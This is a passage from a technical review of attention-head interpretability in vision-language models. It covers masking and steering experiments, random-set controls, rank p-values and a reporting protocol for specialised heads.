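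## Experiments that mask or redirect the selected heads

A head can attend to the right place without affecting the answer, for example because later layers don't use its output or other heads supply the same information. *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (2026) reports an example from *Visual Haystacks*, a test in which a model answers a yes-or-no question about one image out of ten. In four models, the attention of a single head picked out the right image 79% to 84% of the time, but the models answered only 66% to 68% of the questions correctly. This gap of 11 to 16 percentage points understates how much better the head did, because guessing would find the right image about 10% of the time but the right answer 50% of the time.

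To find out whether a model uses a head, a researcher has to change what the head does and measure the effect on the output.

### What masking and steering test

Masking stops the selected heads from attending to chosen tokens, usually the whole image, to test whether the model needs those heads. Steering forces their attention onto a chosen region to test whether the answer changes to match. Kadir and Sonntag point out that a set of heads can pass one test and fail the other. A model may work without heads that could control its answer. It may also depend on heads that can't redirect the answer by themselves, because all the other heads still attend to the rest of the image.

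Both interventions change the logits $z_{ij}$, the match between query and key before softmax turns it into a weight. Steering a head towards a region adds a constant $\beta$ inside the region and subtracts it elsewhere in the image:

$$\tilde{z}_{ij} = \begin{cases} z_{ij} + \beta & \text{if } j \text{ is an image token in the region} \\ z_{ij} - \beta & \text{if } j \text{ is any other image token} \\ z_{ij} & \text{if } j \text{ is a text token} \end{cases}$$

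Masking subtracts $\beta$ from every image token. Gandikota and Bau set $\beta$ to 10,000, and Kadir and Sonntag adopted the same value.

Steering leaves the logits of text tokens unchanged, but the attention weights still add up to 1, so a large boost to the region also takes attention away from the text. Suppose one head puts 0.18 of its attention on the image and another puts 0.05 there, each spread evenly over four regions. These values are close to the averages that Kadir and Sonntag measured for selected heads and for random heads from the same layers. The table shows how much attention the target region receives.

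| Head | No steering | $\beta$ = 3 | $\beta$ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 of attention on the image | 0.045 | 0.52 | 0.999 |
| 0.05 of attention on the image | 0.013 | 0.21 | 0.997 |

At a strength of 3, steering shifts the first head's attention much more than the second's. At 10 or more, both heads attend almost entirely to the target, whatever they did before. Strong steering therefore tests what the model does with a head's output and removes most of the differences in attention that the ranking measured.

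### Steering gaze, image and localization heads

Gandikota and Bau steered Qwen3-VL-8B on 500 new comic strips, made with an image generator, whose six panels each showed a different scene. They asked the model about the main action in the strip without naming a panel, and forced the selected heads to attend to each panel in turn, giving 3,000 targets. Claude Sonnet then chose the panel that each answer described best. The table gives the percentage of answers for which this was the target panel.

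| Heads steered | Gaze heads | Image heads | Localization heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45.3 | 10.0 | 24.3 | 9.8 |
| 50 | 63.2 | 36.2 | 41.7 | 15.7 |
| 100 | 83.1 | 69.0 | 60.2 | 14.6 |
| 150 | 75.6 | 60.8 | 59.5 | 13.8 |
| 200 | 73.0 | 58.2 | 58.8 | 13.5 |

The gaze score is the best guide to which heads to steer, especially when steering only a few. Steering ten image heads works no better than steering ten random ones. With 100, image heads reach 69.0%, but 43 of them are also gaze heads. Steering all 1,152 heads destroys the output, and only 0.9% of the answers match.

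Gandikota and Bau counted an answer as a miss if it was incoherent or nearly identical to the answer without steering. A set of heads with no effect would therefore score close to zero, well below the paper's stated chance level of one in six, or 16.7%. The rule lowers the score of weak controls, and it can also hide a success. In one of the paper's examples, the answer is "Cat discovers treasure map" both without steering and with the heads steered to the first panel.

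Steering the heads can also redirect a description while the model is writing it. Gandikota and Bau changed the target panel every 50 tokens, in an order that never began with the first panel. A judge that was not shown the schedule matched 71.1% of the segments to the scheduled panel, compared with 16.4% for random heads. On 23,452 objects in COCO photographs, the model named the target object in 76.5% of cases when the gaze heads were steered to its box, compared with 25.9% for random heads. These tests make it very unlikely that the result is limited to comic strips.

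The size of the gaze heads' advantage depends on the control. The random heads in the table came from layers 20 to 35, but the gaze heads are mostly in layers 20 to 28. If all 100 gaze heads were in those nine layers, 188 other heads would remain there and 224 in the seven later layers, so more than half of the control heads would come from layers with few gaze heads. When Gandikota and Bau drew the control from the lower half of the gaze ranking, its accuracy rose from 14.6% to 38.6%, and the gaze heads' advantage shrank from 68.5 to 44.5 points. A third control, from the bottom 5% of the ranking, scored 14.7%. (The bottom 5% of 1,152 heads is only 57 heads, so that control must have been smaller or used a different cut-off.) Heads with low gaze scores can evidently steer the answer to some extent, but how well they do so varies a lot with the pool they are drawn from.

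### Choosing the number of heads at the peak

Gandikota and Bau tried eight set sizes between 5 and 200 on the 500 strips and reported the accuracy at the best one. They also compared five steering strengths and five wordings of the question. The 83.1% is the highest value in all three comparisons, so it is subject to the winner's curse.

Strengths of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 all move nearly all of a head's attention to the target, but gave accuracies of 79.8%, 79.8%, 76.8% and 83.1%. This variation gives a rough idea of how large the error might be. Much of it may come from rounding in the computer's arithmetic, so a difference of a few points between two set sizes, such as 83.1% for 100 heads and 79.4% for 125, probably means little. The general result is not in doubt, because even the worst wording gave 64.7%, about 50 points above its control.

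In other models, the choice of size matters much more. These are the results for InternVL3.5-8B:

| Heads steered | Gaze heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.0% | 10.7% |
| 25 | 14.0% | 29.7% |
| 50 | 36.0% | 40.7% |
| 100 | 46.0% | 33.3% |
| 140 | 62.7% | 31.0% |
| 200 | 54.3% | 32.3% |

At the peak, steering with the gaze heads is twice as accurate as steering with random heads, but with 50 heads or fewer, the random heads do better. In this model, the top 25 heads have less effect than a random 25, so reporting only the peak would wrongly suggest that the highest-ranked heads matter most for steering. Choosing the number of heads on half of the strips and measuring accuracy on the other half would remove the selection bias, but readers would still need the full curve to see this pattern.

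Steering is weak in the LLaVA models. LLaVA-1.5-13B reaches at most 39.0%, with 160 heads, and LLaVA-NeXT-7B reaches 35.3%, compared with 26.7% for random heads. Low resolution could be part of the reason. The models' software normally crops a wide strip to its middle, which leaves about one panel, so Gandikota and Bau squeezed the strip into a square instead. This left each panel only four columns of image tokens in LLaVA-1.5. But InternVL3.5-8B had only two or three columns per panel and still reached 62.7%, so low resolution cannot be the whole explanation.

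Gandikota and Bau hypothesise that heads of this kind form only if the vision encoder is trained together with the language model. The LLaVA models and Bunny-3B, which peaked at 8.3%, keep the encoder fixed, but the models also differ in other ways. Weak steering does not rule out information about position in these models' attention, since Kang and colleagues located objects with just three heads of LLaVA-1.5-13B.

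### Comparing selected heads with many random sets

Kadir and Sonntag applied both interventions to the top 100 heads from each of their 12 settings (combinations of question, token position and images). For each setting they also drew 20 layer-matched random sets, which have the same number of heads in each layer as the selected set but share none with it. They read the model's probabilities for the four answer letters directly, so the results do not depend on a judge.

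For steering, they arranged four photographs in a grid, with each answer option corresponding to one cell. If $c$ is the correct option, $d$ is a randomly chosen wrong one, and $\rho$ gives the cell of an option, the score of head set $S$ is

$$\text{CERS}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[P(c \mid S \to \rho(c)) - P(c \mid S \to \rho(d))\big]$$

Contrastive Evidence-Region Steering (CERS) compares the probability the model gives the correct letter when the heads are steered to the correct cell with the probability when they are steered to the wrong one. If these probabilities are 0.80 and 0.65, the item contributes 0.15. Any disruption that is the same in both cases cancels out.

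For masking, they used a question about a single photograph with four possible answers. They asked it once with a matched image, which shows the correct answer, and once with a mismatched image, which shows none of the options. The Necessity Contrast Score, or NCS, compares the two drops in probability:

$$\text{NCS}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[P(c) - P(c \mid \text{mask } S)\big]_{\text{matched}} - \mathbb{E}\big[P(c) - P(c \mid \text{mask } S)\big]_{\text{mismatched}}$$

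For one set, masking lowered the probability of the correct answer from 0.995 to 0.883 with matched images and raised it from 0.217 to 0.230 with mismatched ones. The score is the sum of the sizes of these two changes, 0.112 + 0.013 = 0.125.

The table gives both scores for the 12 sets, with the average steering score of the 20 random sets in brackets. The average masking scores of the random sets were all within 0.004 of zero.

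| Question and token position | Steering, comics | Steering, photographs | Masking, comics | Masking, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal, last token | −0.003 (−0.039) | 0.159 (0.092) | −0.009 | −0.002 |
| Ordinal, question tokens | 0.139 (0.061) | 0.169 (−0.056) | 0.043 | 0.036 |
| Ordinal, answer tokens | 0.033 (−0.079) | 0.073 (0.025) | 0.017 | 0.038 |
| Referring, last token | −0.303 (0.303) | −0.132 (0.257) | 0.002 | −0.002 |
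| Referring, question tokens | 0.173 (−0.086) | 0.148 (0.147) | 0.116 | 0.126 |
| Referring, answer tokens | 0.078 (0.173) | 0.102 (0.084) | 0.030 | 0.010 |

No selected set steered significantly better than its 20 random sets, at least two of which did as well in every setting. The gaze heads, in the first row, had almost no steering effect when chosen on comics. The two sets chosen with a referring question and the last token pushed the model away from the cell they were steered to.

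This is a weak negative result, though, because the random sets varied so much, with single draws scoring anywhere from −0.34 to +0.84. For the set that scored 0.148, the confidence interval for the random average implies a standard deviation of about 0.26 between draws. A selected set would need to score about 0.67 to lie two standard deviations above that average. This spread also makes a single random set a poor control, because a selected set that scored 0.15 could be far above one draw and far below another.

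Masking gave much clearer results. Each of the four sets selected from question tokens lowered accuracy more than any of its 20 random sets, and none of the sets selected from the last token did. The two strongest sets, both selected with a referring question, scored 17.5 and 19.2 standard deviations above the mean of 250 random sets.

Another experiment suggests why the token position matters. When Kadir and Sonntag masked the heads of the strongest set only at the tokens of the question and the answer options, the score was 0.140, at least as high as for masking everywhere. Masking the same heads only at the last token gave a score of 0.000. The model seems to have already taken in the image information it uses by the time it reaches the last token. A method that looks for heads at the last token can therefore find heads that attend to the right panel after the useful transfer has taken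 place.

### Stress tests for masking

The contrast with mismatched images was meant to remove the effect of general damage to the model, but it can't do this well because the model is already guessing on those images, so damage can hardly lower its performance further. Kadir and Sonntag therefore masked the image attention of several other sets of heads that might disrupt the model.

| Heads masked | Number | NCS |
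|---|---|---|
| Strongest selected set | 100 | 0.125 |
| Heads that attend most to the first token | 100 | 0.007 |
| Heads that attend most to text | 100 | 0.005 |
| Three whole layers | 96 | −0.001 |
| Random heads | 200 | 0.020 |
| Random heads | 400 | 0.025 |
| Heads that attend most to images | 100 | −0.002 |

Even masking 400 random heads did far less harm than masking the 100 selected ones. In the last row, the model answered just as well without the image attention of the 100 heads that attend to images most, which is the most informative result for anyone who ranks heads by attention mass.

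The selected heads also work on text. When Kadir and Sonntag masked these heads' attention to text, the probability of the correct answer to a question that needed no picture fell by 0.645. Masking attention to text in 200 random heads lowered it by 0.718, so most groups of this size may depend on text.

They also built a stricter test from grids of four photographs. For each item, it compares the effect of hiding the correct cell from the selected heads with the effect of hiding another cell of the same size, so that any general damage cancels out. The sets selected from question or answer tokens scored between 0.181 and 0.381, out of a possible 0.716, while the sets selected from the last token scored 0.007 or less. The answer-token sets had barely mattered in the test with single photographs, so a model's reliance on a set of heads evidently depends on whether it must find one object among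 several.

### What a rank p-value can show

With many random sets, a researcher can compute a p-value without assuming any particular distribution. Let $R$ be the number of random sets and $b$ the number that score at least as high as the selected set. If selection has nothing to do with the score, the selected set is just one of $R+1$ comparable sets, and it is equally likely to hold any rank among them. The probability that at most $b$ others reach its score is then

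$$p = \frac{b+1}{R+1}$$

This has the same form as the p-value in the permutation test on the maximum score, and the added 1 again keeps it above zero. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) warns against applying a multiple-testing correction to p-values of zero, because zero multiplied by any number of tests is still zero.

With 20 random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. Holm's method for 12 settings requires the smallest p-value to be no more than 0.05/12, so

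$$\frac{1}{R+1} \le \frac{0.05}{12} \quad\Rightarrow\quad R \ge 239$$

No setting could have passed the correction with 20 random sets, however strong its effect. Kadir and Sonntag drew 250 random sets for the two strongest settings. Both beat every draw, which gives a p-value of 1/251, or 0.004, and a Holm-adjusted value of 0.048. Five other settings also beat all their random sets but had only 20 each. The number of random sets drawn for each setting therefore partly explains why only two remain significant.

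Only the ranks provide the p-value, which is 0.004 here. The z-score of 17.5 describes the size of the effect relative to the spread of the random sets. In a normal distribution, a value that far above the mean would have a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁸, but 250 draws give no information about events that rare. If none of the 250 draws reaches a certain score, the true share of random sets that would reach it could still be as high as 1.2%, at 95% confidence. Without an assumption about the shape of the distribution, we can say only that the probability of a value at least $z$ standard deviations above the mean is at most $1/(1+z^2)$, which is 0.003 here.

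The spread of the random sets also does not include the uncertainty from the choice of test items. The score of 0.116 has a standard error of about 0.02 over the 400 items, so it is about six standard errors above zero rather than 17.5. A tiny spread can also make a trivial effect look significant. In the stricter masking test, the gaze heads selected on comics scored only 0.004, but this was higher than all 100 of their random sets, which gives a p-value of 0.010.

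The formula is exact only under certain conditions. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves it for permutations that come from distinct groups of equivalent rearrangements. Layer-matched random sets meet these conditions only approximately, because they exclude the selected heads but can overlap with one another. If 100 selected heads occupy nine layers with 32 heads each, about 21 heads per layer remain and each random set uses about 11 of them, so two random sets share about half of their heads. Their scores will be more alike than those of independent draws, which can make the p-value too small. This hardly matters for an effect of 17 standard deviations, but it could matter for a borderline one.

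### Why the two steering studies differ

Gandikota and Bau could steer answers with 83.1% accuracy, while Kadir and Sonntag could not distinguish the same kind of heads from random ones. Both results can be correct, because the experiments differ in several ways:

| | Gandikota and Bau | Kadir and Sonntag |
|---|---|---|
| Picture | Six comic panels in a row | Four photographs in a grid |
| Task | Describe the main action | Choose one of four letters |
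| Steering | While the model reads and writes | In one pass, with no text written |
| Measurement | A judge matches the answer to a panel | Probability of the correct letter |
| Control | One random set from layers 20 to 35 | 20 layer-matched random sets |

Unlike a free description, the test with letters requires the model to connect a cell with an option, and redirecting attention may not be enough for that. Steering throughout the answer could also have more effect than steering once. Another difference is that the judge must name one panel for any coherent answer, even one that summarises the whole strip.

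Steering strength may matter most. In a small pilot study, Kadir and Sonntag lowered $\beta$ from 10,000 to 3. The two sets selected with a referring question and question tokens then scored 0.869 and 0.789 on steering, compared with averages of −0.103 and 0.204 for their random sets. The gaze heads selected on comics scored 0.308, above all their random sets, but those selected on photographs did not stand out from theirs. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a strength of 3 has a much larger effect on heads that already attend to the image than on other heads. However, with five random sets per setting, the smallest possible p-value is 1/6, so the pilot needs repeating with more random sets.

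Kadir and Sonntag also built 14 pointing tasks by converting existing benchmarks into grids, but three of the tasks turned out to contain clues that gave away the answer. On the other 11, the top 20 gaze heads scored 0.139 and one random set of heads scored 0.102, or 73% as much. The difference of 0.037 has a confidence interval from 0.025 to 0.049, which accounts only for variation in the choice of test items. A different random set could have changed the difference by more than this interval suggests.

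The same tasks on eight other models give more support to the gaze heads, which scored higher than the random set in all eight, though by only 0.003 in InternVL3.5-8B. If selected sets were no better than random ones and the models were independent, the chance of this result would be 1 in 256. Five of the eight are Qwen models, so they are not fully independent, but the results still suggest that selected heads steer somewhat better than random heads and that testing a single model is a poor way to detect the difference. Running Gandikota and Bau's comic-strip test with a few hundred layer-matched random sets would show whether this holds for that task.

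Kadir and Sonntag derive a protocol for reporting specialised heads from these problems. A study should state the question, images and token positions it used to select the heads, and show how the results change with the number of heads selected. It should compare the selected set with many random sets matched on layer and image attention, and report where the selected set ranks among them. To claim that a model needs certain heads, a study must also compare them with sets chosen to cause general damage.

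The protocol also requires checks on any converted benchmark. In one such benchmark, the model should have scored nearly 1 when the prompt named the correct cell, but it scored 0.28 because the region labels were lost in the conversion. In another, the model answered 85.0% of the questions correctly with a blank image and 82.5% with the real one, so no experiment on image heads could give a meaningful result with those questions.

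### Selecting heads by their effects

Masking can also help decide how many heads to include. Park and colleagues masked the top 5, 10, 20 and 50 heads in four vision-language models and measured how well the models located objects. Masking five heads had a weak or inconsistent effect, while masking ten did substantial damage. In *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026), masking the top 1% of heads left much of the model's ability to retrieve information from images intact, and masking the top 10% made the model repeat itself. The final set was the top 5%, or 58 heads. Repetitive output suggests that the set has begun to include heads the model needs for writing in general.

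A more thorough approach uses attention only to make a shortlist. Erramilli (2026), in *ObserverBench*, applied it to the 784 heads of the language model Qwen2.5-7B. Each prompt listed three pairs, such as "A red, B blue, C green", and later repeated one of the letters. The question was which heads help the model to favour the matching colour. The selection had four stages, each on separate prompts where the model's behaviour was involved:

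1. Rank all 784 heads by their attention to the correct value relative to the two wrong ones.
2. Disable each of the top 32 heads individually, by replacing its output with an average.
3. Keep eight heads with reliable effects, using the lower end of each confidence interval and allowing at most two heads per layer.
4. Disable all eight together on 256 new prompts, and compare them with eight control heads from the same layers.

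Erramilli measured the model's preference for the correct value as the difference between its logit and a combined logit for the two wrong values. Disabling the selected heads lowered this difference by 3.454, while disabling the control heads lowered it by 0.170. The typical odds favouring the correct value fell by a factor of about 32 with the selected heads disabled and 1.2 with the control heads disabled. The gap between these two reductions is 3.284, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.053 to 3.520. None of the 256 prompts was used to select the heads, so the winner's curse does not inflate this estimate.

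The experiment did not test the 752 heads outside the shortlist, so it would miss a head that matters without attending to the correct value. It was also limited to prompts where the model already preferred the correct value by a clear margin. Before this filtering, the correct value was the model's most likely next token on only 24% of prompts.

Testing heads individually can also miss how they work together. Erramilli disabled every combination of the eight heads and tried to predict the effects on new prompts. Adding up a separate effect for each head gave an average error of 0.121. Including interactions between pairs of heads reduced it to 0.040. Some heads therefore matter more or less depending on which others are active. In GPT-2 small, for example, backup heads are known to compensate when a researcher disables the main heads for a task, so a head that has no effect when disabled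 alone may still be part of the mechanism.

Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, left attention scores out of the selection altogether. They took 50 photographs and made a copy of each with one object removed. For every head, they ran the model on the copy but inserted the head's output from the original. They then measured how far this moved the model towards the right answer, using perplexity, which is higher the less probability the model gives to the answer:

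$$\text{MF} = \frac{P_{\text{removed}} - P_{\text{patched}}}{P_{\text{removed}} - P_{\text{original}}}$$

If the perplexity is 5 without the object, 2 with it and 4.4 after inserting one head's output, the mediation fraction (MF) is 0.2, because inserting that output produces a fifth of the drop from 5 to 2. Most heads had an MF near zero. In LLaVA-1.5, the exceptions were mostly in layers 11 to 16, which also contain the top two localization heads that Kang and colleagues identified in the 7B model. In InternVL3.5-8B, the exceptions were in layers 16 to 22.

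Schaumlöffel and colleagues selected heads separately for locating an object and for recognising it, and describe the two groups as largely distinct. However, in LLaVA-1.5-7B, the top 50 heads for each task have 20 in common, far more than the 2.4 or so expected by chance. Disabling the recognition heads also greatly reduced the model's ability to locate objects, which suggests that it identifies an object before working out its position.

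Disabling the heads for locating objects did more damage than disabling an equal number of heads with a mediation fraction near zero. This confirms that the ranking separates important heads from unimportant ones, but the control is weak because the researchers chose heads with no measurable effect, and most of them lie outside the layers where the important heads are concentrated. Random heads drawn from the same layers as the important heads would have been a stricter comparison.

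### Heads that matter without carrying a computation

Even a well-controlled masking experiment shows only that the model needs a head. It does not show what the head contributes. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, separates four kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Test |
|---|---|
| Necessity | Disabling the head harms one type of task more than others |
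| Decodability | A simple classifier can read the task from the head's output |
| Repair | Restoring the head's original output in the same prompt undoes the damage |
| Transfer | Moving the output to another prompt also moves the requested computation |

Quirke tested attention heads in three language models on arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and times. One promising head was head 0 of layer 0 in Qwen2.5-7B, on questions such as what time it will be three hours after a given time. Disabling this head and four others lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 for other task types. Restoring head 0's output while the model read the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from disabling that head.

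If that head represented "add", moving its output from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt should make the model add. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209. But when Quirke took the output from a prompt that asked for the same computation as the target prompt, that log-probability rose by 1.338. The head's output carried something about the prompt in general rather than the instruction to add. This is plausible because the head is in the first layer, where it has access only to individual tokens and their positions.

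The head passed the first three tests and failed the fourth. So did the other seven heads and groups of heads in Quirke's main comparison that the models needed while reading the prompt. For some, moving the output had almost no effect, and for others it changed the answer's probability no more than the control did. Without the control, the rise of 1.209 would have looked like a successful transfer.

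A failed transfer does not prove that the model has no reusable representation of the computation. Quirke checked the method on cases known to have such a representation. The method raised success from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt specified a different task. In a small model trained for the purpose, it worked in one of three training runs, and the other two had not formed a suitable representation. The main transfer tests covered about eight of the 15 combinations of model and task, used 25 questions per task, and mostly lack confidence intervals. They examined only attention heads, so other parts of the model, or several heads together, could carry the computation.
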